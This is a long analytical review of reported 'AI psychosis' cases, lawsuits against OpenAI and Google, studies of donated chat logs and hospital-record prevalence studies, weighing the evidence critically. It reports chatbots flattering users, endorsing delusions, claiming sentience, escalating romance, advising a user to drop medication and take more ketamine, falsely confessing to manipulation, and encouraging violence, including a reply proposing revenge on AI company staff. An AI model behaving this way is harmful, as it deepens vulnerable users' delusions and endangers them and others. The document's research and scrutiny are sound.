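It remained unclear whether Brooks had been psychotic, even with a complete chat log. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of it for the newspaper saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and considered his cannabis use significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without such problems, and his therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. He also gave up the belief after the authorities did not respond and another chatbot contradicted it, whereas a delusion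 in the strict sense would probably have persisted.

### Spiritual missions

A *Rolling Stone* article in May 2025 first drew wide attention to spiritual cases, but its evidence is much thinner. It grew out of a Reddit thread in which a teacher wrote that her partner believed ChatGPT was giving him the answers to the universe. The magazine interviewed other people, most of them anonymous, about their spouses or partners. One woman's husband, a mechanic, believed he had brought ChatGPT to life, and it had given him the title "spark bearer".

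The magazine saw only fragments of these conversations, such as a photograph of one exchange. A relative can describe a change in behaviour that the user may not notice, but usually can't say whether the user or the chatbot first brought up the mission. Some of the relatives were also separating from the user, which probably made them describe the user's new religion less generously.

In later reports, users tell more of the story themselves. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) features Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles. In April 2025 she went to the beach for a sunset date with another writer, called Aven, and nobody came. Her belief included a time and a place, so events could contradict it, whereas a belief in a cosmic mission may never be tested this way.

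### A simulated world

In June 2025, *The New York Times* described Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who asked ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. It advised him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, to take more ketamine and to have as little contact as possible with other people. Torres and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality.

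He gave the newspaper a transcript of more than 2,000 pages from a single week, so the quotations are well supported, but the transcript covers less of his history with ChatGPT than Brooks's record covers of his. The drug use makes the cause harder to judge, as it did for the London patient who had taken psilocybin, but here the chatbot also recommended more of the drug.

When Torres grew suspicious, ChatGPT said it had manipulated him and twelve other people, and encouraged him to alert journalists. There is no reason to believe the claim about the twelve others. A chatbot that agrees with a user's grand theory may agree just as readily that it has been plotting against him, and this confession reads like an example of that.

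The same article described Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old man with diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. He believed that a conscious being called Juliet lived inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. He died in an encounter with police in April 2025. Taylor had a serious mental illness before he encountered the Juliet persona, whereas Torres reported no earlier mental illness.

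### Persecution and violence

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had come to believe that she was spying on him and trying to kill him. ChatGPT's replies had affirmed his fear that she was putting drugs into his car's air vents, and had described symbols on a restaurant receipt as linking her to a demon.

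Soelberg had posted videos of his chats on social media, and *The Wall Street Journal* relied largely on these to report the case. He chose which chats to show, and presumably posted the replies that supported him. Lawyers for his mother's estate allege that OpenAI refused to give them the full chat history. The public chats contain no discussion of killing his mother, so the missing ones are especially important.

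Two estates are suing OpenAI over the same deaths. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) summarises their allegations. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg's own estate alleges that it told him that he was not crazy, that someone had implanted computer chips in his brain and that his friends wanted him dead. His estate's lawyers mention his divorce in 2018 and his struggle with alcohol, and write that he was "more than ready to believe" in this delusional world. This concession suggests ChatGPT may have amplified an existing tendency rather than produced a delusion in a healthy man.

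A similar case in Northern Ireland ended without a death. Adam Hourican, a 50-year-old father with no history of psychosis, spent weeks talking to Ani, an animated character that runs on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Futurism, which drew on a BBC investigation, Ani told him that xAI had hired a company to watch him and that its operatives were coming to kill him, and he armed himself. Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading* reports that the BBC gathered 14 accounts from people who said they had developed delusions after using AI. A repost of the BBC story by Hiru News adds that BBC reporters had seen "various chat logs" in which the chatbot suggested or embellished the idea that the user was in danger, so the evidence goes beyond the users' own accounts, though the record is incomplete.

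The oldest well-known case predates ChatGPT. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle, had an AI girlfriend called Sarai on the companion app Replika. According to McGill University, he thought he was a Sith assassin from *Star Wars*, and Sarai played along. The evidence in his criminal case received more scrutiny than a newspaper story normally does. Prosecutors read messages aloud in court, and the judge heard from psychiatrists. The judge found that Chail had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic, so the plan Sarai encouraged seems to have had earlier origins.

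### The Human Line Project

The Human Line Project has the largest collection of cases. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, set it up in 2025 with Brooks and a few others. One of Brisson's relatives had become convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and had been hospitalized involuntarily for three weeks. Brisson found little help for families, so he searched Reddit for similar experiences and invited people to describe theirs in an online form.

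According to reports from early 2026, the collection had almost 300 cases and at least 14 linked deaths, and most members reported no psychiatric history. Hiru News reported 414 cases in 31 countries by May 2026. The support group is smaller, with around 200 members, including relatives and friends of users. Many of their stories involve ChatGPT, but members have also described disturbing conversations with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

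Each case in this collection is a story someone chose to report, a much looser standard than a diagnosis. The rise from almost 300 to 414 cases within months could reflect more illness, or more people hearing of the project. "Linked" deaths are deaths that people connect with chatbot use, and we can't tell from the number how many of the people who died would have lived without it.

The finding that most members report no psychiatric history needs particular caution. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* cites Joseph Pierre, one of the psychiatrists who described Ms. A, who thinks troubling cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems, but accepts that some happen in people without any. Both accounts can be true if the people who join the group differ from those who become ill. Someone with a long history of schizophrenia, or their family, may attribute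 a relapse to the schizophrenia and never look for a group about chatbots. Many people also have no recorded history only because they never saw a psychiatrist.

### The lawsuits of 2025

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. On 6 November the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California. Four concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. The plaintiffs in the other three, Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, are alive.

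The plaintiffs in all eight suits allege that ChatGPT is a defective product because its design was unreasonably dangerous and OpenAI failed to warn users. In California, a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product, which means the injured person need not prove carelessness. The plaintiffs also allege unfair business practices and negligence, which does require proof of carelessness. In four of the suits over deaths, they cite the state's law against aiding or encouraging suicide, because breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence. Shamblin's parents also allege manslaughter.

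All eight suits involve GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT. The plaintiffs allege that its defects include its memory of intimate details, humanlike manner, sycophancy and constant availability, and that OpenAI released it despite internal warnings. Each plaintiff still has to show that the alleged defect caused the harm. Psychiatrists can leave that question open, but a jury would have to decide whether the defect more likely than not caused the harm.

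The court papers behind the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) show why readers should not treat lawyers' descriptions as diagnoses. The lawyers who filed the November suits wanted a single judge to manage all eight cases, so they had to show that the cases had much in common. They attributed "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people, including Raine, whose case mainly concerns suicidal thoughts. Their summaries also list wrongful death among the claims of Madden and Irwin, who are alive, and give Enneking's age as both 32 and 26. These are probably copying errors, but they suggest that the lawyers did not write the summaries as individual medical histories.

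Raine's father and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed coordination, while OpenAI supported it. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination for twelve cases, which now included the Adams suit, and recommended San Francisco as the site. He paused the cases until a coordination judge was assigned.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Most of the suits are against OpenAI, but Google faces one over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, who died by suicide in October 2025. His father alleges that Gemini convinced his son he was on a covert mission to free his sentient AI wife from federal agents. If the allegations are true, Gavalas's delusions combined romantic, grandiose and persecutory themes, and the problem is not limited to GPT-4o.

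In July 2026 a California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, he alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into intense delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes the complaint as reportedly the first to focus on disabled people. His lawyers can argue that a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to have bipolar disorder and should design its product accordingly. That may be easier to establish than a claim that ChatGPT made a healthy man ill.

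More suits followed on 14 October, and Tech Justice Law (2026), formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, announced three of them. Mariah Hill, who longed to communicate with a dead loved one, and Garrett Works, who wanted an authoritative source of information, both allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Both are recovering. Hill's case sounds similar to Ms. A's, although the press release gives no comparable medical detail.

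The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. One lawyer calls this a "catastrophic distortion of reality". Such conversations could be very dangerous for a teenager, but a bleak philosophy is not a delusion, and counting his death as a delusion case would make that category less precise.

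On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own courts, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI deceived the public, and especially parents, by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. Encouraging paranoia and delusions is one of many examples they give, which also include dangerous medical advice and even poor tax advice. The states can therefore challenge the company's safety claims without basing the whole case on one person's psychosis.

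### OpenAI's answers and the rulings

OpenAI called the November cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" in a statement to NPR, and said it was working to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In the Raine case, it argues that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that he misused the product. Defendants can raise the argument about a person's history in almost any case of this kind, and the psychiatric case reports show how hard it can be to rebut.

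Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The suit is not a delusion case, but OpenAI could make a similar argument about Adams, who was harmed by a user's actions rather than by her own use of ChatGPT.

OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because the Adams suit was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's. The ruling lets both suits continue but does not decide whether the allegations are true.

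Another ruling that month may do more to improve the evidence. A woman had sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs. Such orders can give lawyers access to conversations that a user never posted and a family cannot open. They could also reveal replies that help the company, such as repeated advice to see a doctor.

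In January 2026 the companion service Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by families in four states, on undisclosed terms. One of the suits concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot character. An undisclosed settlement can help a family, but it doesn't resolve the factual dispute.

### Which cases become public

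Reporters prefer cases with a death, an arrest or an extraordinary belief, and a person who uses a chatbot during a mild manic episode, recovers after sleeping and feels embarrassed is unlikely to call a newspaper. Reporters also depend on who contacts them, which chatbots can influence. ChatGPT encouraged Torres to go to the press, and technology reporters at *The New York Times* had received a number of messages from people who believed they had unlocked hidden knowledge with its help. Journalists have a much harder time finding someone whose chatbot told them to keep quiet, as the Danish student's did.

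The publicity then helps to bring more cases to light. James, a man in upstate New York who had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, recognised himself when he read about Brooks in the *Times*, and joined the Human Line. A Grok user called Jim, whose story the Pulitzer Center published, came across the group in a news article months after his crisis. The articles helped both men, but people who come to understand their experience through a published story may also remember it in that story's terms, which could make the accounts look more alike than the experiences were.

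In his first week of collecting accounts, Brisson wrote to about 25 people who had posted about such experiences. Around ten replied, and their answers included six deaths or hospitalisations. That proportion is a misleading guide to how often such episodes lead to death or hospitalisation, because he had contacted only people who already thought something had gone badly wrong, and those with the worst stories probably had the most reason to answer.

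Lawyers select cases even more strictly, looking for serious harm, a defendant who can pay and a client whose troubles seem to begin with the product. The firms behind the November suits said they were investigating dozens of other potential claimants, and outsiders can't tell how the ones they chose compare with the rest. ChatGPT's prominence in the suits is also weak evidence that it is more dangerous than its rivals. The plaintiffs' petition cites a report that about 72% of chatbot users had used it, so it would dominate the cases even if every chatbot carried the same risk.

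Some of these biases lead to undercounting. People who still believe their chatbot is divine do not join a recovery group, and some of those who died left no relative who knew about the conversations. The published stories also come mostly from North America and Britain. The public record therefore can't show whether such cases are common or rare.

It is also easy to count the same person several times. Brooks appears in the *Times*, in NPR's report and in a lawsuit, and he helped to found the Human Line. Reviews can also inflate the total, as they do with the clinical cases. In October 2026, Dupré (2026) reported in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* on a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The headline continues with the claim that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological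 harms". The paper draws on existing research about emotional relationships with chatbots and links them to outcomes such as worse mental health symptoms and harmful advice, so it should not count as a new set of patients. Researchers have begun to analyse whole chat logs donated by users, which depend less on a reporter's or lawyer's choice of quotations.

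## What happens inside these conversations?

The largest analysis of donated chat logs, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The Stanford-led team counted how often these people and their chatbots made certain kinds of statements, such as declarations of love or claims that the chatbot was conscious. The study is the best evidence so far on what chatbots write during a delusional spiral, although some of its best-known percentages are less reliable than they seem.

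### How the researchers coded the logs

Many of the donors belonged to the Human Line Project, and the researchers reached others through media contacts. Some of the 19 had already appeared in widely read news stories. Eleven sent files that recorded which model they had used, while the other eight sent PDF or Word documents without that information. Software replaced names and other identifying details with invented ones.

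ChatGPT lets users edit a message or ask for a different reply, which splits the conversation into branches. The researchers kept one branch of each conversation, so their data do not show how often users rejected a sober reply and asked for another.

The researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing one kind of message. Five are for sycophancy, eight for delusional content, five for the relationship between user and chatbot, eight for suicide or violence, and two for the user's isolation and mental health diagnoses. A user's message counts as delusional thinking if it expresses apparently sincere belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. Fiction, jokes and widely shared beliefs such as astrology or the common religions do not count. This is close to the clinical definition of a delusion, but does not require the belief to persist despite contrary evidence, which a single message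 can hardly show.

To count the messages that matched each code, a language model received every message along with the three before it and a description of the code. It then gave a reason, quoted the relevant words and scored the match from 0 to 10. A message counted if it scored at least 7 or 9, depending on the code.

To check this method, team members judged 560 messages, with three people rating each one. For each code, they took ten messages that the model had flagged and ten at random. The model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time, but raters who guessed yes and no at the same rates would agree about 49% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible. Here that is about (77.9 − 49) ÷ (100 − 49), and the paper reports .566. This is only moderate agreement, but the human raters didn't agree with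 each other much more, scoring .613 on a similar measure.

The model's mistakes were mostly false alarms. It missed only 8 of the 191 messages that most of the humans flagged, but it flagged 116 that most of them did not. Among the 280 random messages, the model flagged 49 and the humans flagged 25. Many of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high, and some codes are much less reliable than others.

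| Kind of message | Written by | Average share of messages | Flags the human majority upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or encouragement | Chatbot | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Grand significance ascribed to the user or their ideas | Chatbot | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsement of a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claim or suggestion that it is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Romantic interest | Chatbot | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
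| Belief that the chatbot is sentient | User | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| Delusional thinking | User | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Romantic interest | User | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The last column is only a rough guide because there were so few test messages per code. It still suggests that the 21.2% for claims of sentience is much more reliable than the 37.5% for grand significance, a code on which the human raters also disagreed with one another.

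Each share in the table is the average of the 19 participants' individual percentages. This keeps the heaviest users from dominating the results, since two people account for nearly half of all the messages. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model of mutual influence to the same logs and pooled all the messages instead of averaging across people. They found that 15.3% of user messages and 28.6% of chatbot messages endorsed a delusion, almost the same as the averages in the table. But pooling raises the share of chatbot messages that were romantic from 9.1% to more than a fifth, so a few heavy users must account for most of the romantic messages.

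### Flattery, sentience and love

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one form of sycophancy. Moore and colleagues say the most common form was summarizing what the user had just said, at 36.3% of messages, but by their own counts praise and encouragement were far more common. The 70% figure is also broad, since it includes plain summaries and remarks like "You're on the right track," which a good listener might offer.

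The pattern is more worrying when the chatbot combines these habits, restating the user's idea, extending it and then telling the user how important it is. When one user mentioned that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". When participants brought up evidence against their beliefs, the chatbot sometimes explained it away. One person tried to check their beliefs against reality by sharing articles and the accounts of people they knew, but the chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

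The chatbots endorsed delusions in a larger share of their messages than the users did. This does not show that the chatbots were leading the users, because a longer message is more likely to contain an implausible claim. In Allan Brooks's log, ChatGPT wrote more than ten times as many words as he did.

The study found signs of delusions in more than 45% of all messages. That figure covers all eight codes for delusional content, including mystical talk of awakening or resonance, and chatbots overstating their own abilities. Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* reports it as nearly half of messages containing "delusional ideas contrary to shared reality", but the figures of 15.5% for users and 29.4% for chatbots come closer to measuring that.

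All 19 participants wrote at some point as though the chatbot were conscious, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. One chatbot wrote, "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul". The study counts "I love you" as a claim of sentience, so its categories for sentience and romance overlap. Every participant sent at least one romantic message, and 15 sent five or more.

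After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so the probabilities rose by smaller factors. The chatbots clearly went along with these advances, but the size of the effect is less surprising than it sounds, because the usual odds come from conversations on every subject, and both characters in a love scene usually declare their love.

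Nine logs contain new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, nine contain discussions of AI sentience, and six contain rituals. Participants who believed their chatbot was unique and conscious worried that the company would erase it. They wrote elaborate coded messages to preserve its memory and to check, at the start of a new session, that it was still theirs. One user pasted a text describing the chatbot's personality into many conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot then claimed that the text had produced "emergent behavior". Pasting in such a text instructs the chatbot how to behave, though the user may feel that the chatbot recognizes them.

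### Why romantic conversations are longer

Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They seem to have continued for more than 1.5 times as long after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, but the paper's wording is garbled, and Jared Moore, who led the study, told Dupré that the increase was to about double in both cases.

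The researchers obtained these results from a regression, a method that estimates how one quantity varies with others. They ran one for each code:

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + b₂ × (fraction of the conversation already over) + error

The ratio e^b₁ compares how many messages typically follow one with the code and how many follow one without it at the same relative point in a conversation. A ratio of 2 means that twice as many messages typically follow one with the code.

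The regression mostly reflects the fact that romantic messages occur in long conversations, so it cannot show that declarations of love keep people talking. At any given fraction of the way through a conversation, the number of messages left depends only on the total length. Suppose somebody has a 1,000-message romance with a chatbot and a 20-message exchange about a tax form. Halfway through, 500 messages remain in the romance and 10 in the other conversation. The regression would link romantic messages with a remainder 50 times as long, even if the person would have talked just as long that night about something else.

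Romance could prolong a conversation, a long conversation could give romance time to develop, or loneliness could lead to both. The researchers accounted for the similarity of each person's messages when calculating margins of error, but they did not restrict their comparisons to messages from the same person. They acknowledge that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. Dupré goes further and describes such messages as doubling user engagement. A company could test this fairly safely by switching off romantic replies for a random group of users and measuring whether they talk less.

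### Replies to suicidal and violent statements

Because these messages are sensitive, two of the researchers reread every user message that the language model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They kept 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, then looked at what the chatbot wrote in the next few messages.

The chatbot acknowledged the person's pain after 66.2% of the suicidal messages and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. These figures total more than 100% because a chatbot can do several of these things in a row.

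The chatbots responded worse to violent messages. They discouraged violence after 16.7% of these messages and encouraged or facilitated it after 33.3%. One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but a chart in the same paper and the team's later summary both give 33.3%, so the passage almost certainly uses the discouragement figure by mistake.

The press coverage treated these percentages with too little caution. The researchers reread the users' messages but relied on the language model to classify the chatbots' replies. In the earlier check, the human majority upheld only 3 of 10 flags for encouraging violence and 3 of 10 for discouraging it, so the true rates could be quite different. The sample is also small. A third of 82 messages is fewer than 30, and only two participants sent five or more violent messages each, while three sent that many suicidal messages. Moore described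 such exchanges to Dupré as "edge cases" among these users, though "obviously concerning".

Some individual replies are alarming whatever the correct percentage. One man wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. The researchers' summaries describe a participant, possibly the same man, who was in love with the chatbot and believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to die. That participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

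### From career advice to a wedding

The researchers also briefly summarise each participant's story. In one, a person started by asking the chatbot for career advice. Over time, the chatbot seems to have become the main place where this person worked through their thoughts. The conversations turned increasingly to spiritual life and romance, with frequent mentions of divinity and a goddess. By then the chatbot was playing several characters, and the person began to plan a wedding with one of them.

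Ordinary use doesn't end at any single message in this summary. Career advice can easily lead to questions about what one wants from life, and those can lead to spirituality. A wedding plan could be part of a game, and a reader can't tell from the log alone how literally the user meant it. The researchers list belief in a sentient AI among the themes, which suggests that the plan was more than a game.

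Another participant was discussing physics when the chatbot gave a wrong explanation, which led them to conclude that they had invented a way to see into the future. They decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. This false belief came partly from the chatbot's factual error, while role-play seems to have mattered more in the wedding case.

Interviews give a fuller account of how such changes feel. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, a companion study from the same research group, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had experienced such a spiral. They recruited participants from an online community for people with these experiences, so some may also have donated logs. Participants often started with practical tasks, such as work or creative projects, before moving to emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration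 on a big idea. One described first using the chatbot "as a resource tool" and later for "emotional venting". Some came to see it as an intellectual authority, and several came to believe it was alive.

The collaborations covered subjects such as quantum physics, cryptography and philosophy, according to *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, a conference poster on these 60- to 90-minute interviews. One participant said the chatbot had played on the wish for "discovery and visibility and validation", which may help explain why its praise affected people so strongly. Some rejected their relatives' worries. Some published their work, contacted outsiders or sought patents. Participants also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. One had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

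The logs and interviews suggest a typical course. The user starts with ordinary use and moves to a personal or grand subject. The user and chatbot then develop an idea together while the chatbot praises it, and the user comes to see the chatbot as a conscious being, an authority or a partner. The belief starts to interfere with sleep, work and relationships, and the user sometimes acts on it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes much the same pattern, in which innocuous everyday use gradually gives way to conversations where the chatbot affirms and amplifies unusual beliefs.

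The order of events in a spiral is more reliable than their timing. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) proposes four phases, in which the conversation starts with mundane topics in the first three exchanges and delusions harden by the seventh to ninth. These phases are theoretical and were designed for simulated conversations, and a real spiral can take far longer. Brooks's lasted three weeks, and the longest conversation in the donated logs has 5,067 messages. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) found a median of 12 months of chatbot use in the 64 reports that gave a figure. That presumably includes months of harmless use, so it does not measure how long the spirals lasted.

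### How far the 19 logs can be generalised

Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 written reports from the Human Line Project, about half of them from relatives, partners or friends. The reports provide a rough check on whether the people who donated logs are typical of those who report such harm. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. Of these, 46% involved a belief that the AI was conscious, a share similar to the 9 of 19 logs that discuss AI sentience. Only 16% involved a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery, compared with 9 of the 19 logs. Perhaps people who have spent months on a theory with a chatbot are more likely to keep the log and give it to researchers, while people whose messages are mostly romantic may prefer to keep them private.

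The reports described the chatbot as validating the belief in 49% of the delusion cases. They may have left out validation that occurred, since they are short and often written by someone who had not seen the conversation, which could explain why the figure seems low compared with the logs. Both groups consist of people who already blamed a chatbot for what had happened, so neither can show how chatbots talk to people with delusions who never complained, or who were talked out of a belief by a chatbot.

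The logs also come mostly from one model. Where the researchers could identify the model, GPT-4o accounted for 81% of chats and GPT-5 for about 12%. GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but the logs contain too few GPT-5 conversations for a fair comparison. Only four participants gave their age and gender, and the researchers had no diagnoses or medical outcomes for most participants.

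Even GPT-4o might have answered the same messages differently. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took short stretches from 18 participants' logs and had GPT-4o write new replies to the users' messages. Delusional behaviours appeared in 50.3% of the new replies, compared with 86.2% of the originals, most of which GPT-4o had probably also written. Part of the gap arises because the researchers had picked these stretches for their harmful replies, so new replies were likely to look better. The original app may also have used memories of earlier conversations or hidden instructions that the test left out.

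The biggest gap is that the researchers did not code logs from a comparison group of people who used GPT-4o just as heavily and stayed well. The model may have praised those people in two-thirds of its messages too, in which case praise alone would not explain why these 19 came to harm.

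## How common is it, and who is most at risk?

Researchers in Tennessee and Denmark searched the notes of everyone who received psychiatric care in a large health system over about three years. They found AI-associated delusions in roughly one or two of every 10,000 patients. The true figure is probably higher, because staff rarely ask about chatbots. OpenAI's estimate for its own users looks larger, but it includes people who show signs of illness whether or not a chatbot contributed. The hospital records are also the best evidence on who is at risk, and they point most clearly to people in a first episode of psychosis.

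### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, so they reviewed the centre's records. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (Bergson and colleagues, 2026) covers the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and April 2026.

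The researchers searched the notes for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They excluded notes that did not concern AI and patients whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. This left 73 patients aged 17 to 81, about two-thirds of them men. Three raters read the notes and judged that 28 patients had AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had brought on or worsened their symptoms. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but nothing in their notes showed that they had used a chatbot. The remaining 17 used chatbots for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes.

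The raters also assigned the chatbot one of the four roles from Torous's typology in each of the 28 AI psychosis cases. The chatbot was an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one. Since the roles can overlap, the six "object" cases may include some in which the chatbot also made things worse. Psychiatric News lists the study's single site and the rating system's lack of clinical validation as limitations.

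The 28 cases amount to 0.013% of the patients, or about one in 7,700. Most people who receive mental health care have depression, anxiety or some other condition without psychosis, so the rate among patients with psychosis could be much higher. If one in twenty of the Vanderbilt patients had a psychotic illness, and all 28 cases were among them, the rate in that group would be about 0.26%, or one in 385. Vanderbilt may also be unusual, since the researchers looked there because colleagues had already noticed cases.

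Some of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use may have used a chatbot. If all of them had, and it had made them worse, the total would double to 56 patients, which is still only 0.026%. A larger uncertainty is how many affected patients had notes that never mentioned AI.

### The Danish records

Østergaard, the psychiatrist who predicted such delusions in 2023, ran the other study with two colleagues at Aarhus (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*). They searched records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. According to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026), the services treated nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025, and staff wrote more than ten million notes about them. The search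 terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, which the team obtained by asking ChatGPT how people usually misspell its name (Petrova, 2026).

The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them independently and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. They identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use might have been harmful. The most common problem was worsening delusions, which eleven of them had. In six cases, suicidal thoughts seemed to have worsened or the patient had asked a chatbot about self-harm. Five patients with eating disorders had used chatbots to fixate on calories. A few others had worse mania, or used a chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

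The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks.

Eleven patients had worsened delusions, about 0.02% of the total, or one in 4,900. This figure is more useful than the 30% (38 of 126), which does not show how often chatbots harm the psychiatric patients who use them, because a nurse has more reason to record that a chatbot agreed with a patient's fear of the neighbours than that it helped with a shopping list.

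That is close to the Vanderbilt figure, which makes both slightly more credible. But both studies depend on staff mentioning a chatbot, so the results may agree because Danish and American clinicians mention chatbots about equally rarely.

### Undercounting and the missing wave

To appear in either study, a patient has to become ill enough to need care and receive it in that study's health system. The patient or a relative then has to mention the chatbot, and a clinician has to record it in words that the search will find. Cases drop out at every step. Nobody knows the real proportions, but if half of the affected people reached a psychiatrist, and one in five of those had a note about their chatbot, the records would contain only a tenth of the cases.

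The Danish staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search terms would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or Replika. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that "we are only seeing the tip of the iceberg". This is plausible, but the recorded cases are not enough to estimate the total. The notes can also exaggerate the problem, because a clinician may blame a chatbot for a decline that would have happened anyway. For this reason, the Danish team calls the harm only potential.

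Notes about harmful use became more frequent over the Danish study period. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes, so the increase does not show that harm became more common. Greater awareness may also partly explain why most of the Vanderbilt cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

The Vanderbilt clinicians had the impression of a rise, but their numbers largely fit Torous's experience in Boston, where the wave of patients he expected never came. In the Harvard Gazette he says psychiatrists generally agree that people are not coming to hospital saying "AI caused this", and he is comfortable calling the catalyst role very rare. Vanderbilt's 28 patients in about 40 months amount to fewer than one a month across an entire medical centre, so one psychiatrist could easily see none. Only three of the 28 were catalyst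 cases.

His observation is weaker evidence about chatbots that amplify an existing delusion. A man who believes that his chatbot has revealed a conspiracy will probably tell hospital staff about the conspiracy, and they may not learn of the chatbot unless they ask. Sakata's dozen hospital patients in San Francisco, all within a few months of 2025, could reflect a real difference between cities, or simply that he asked his patients about chatbots.

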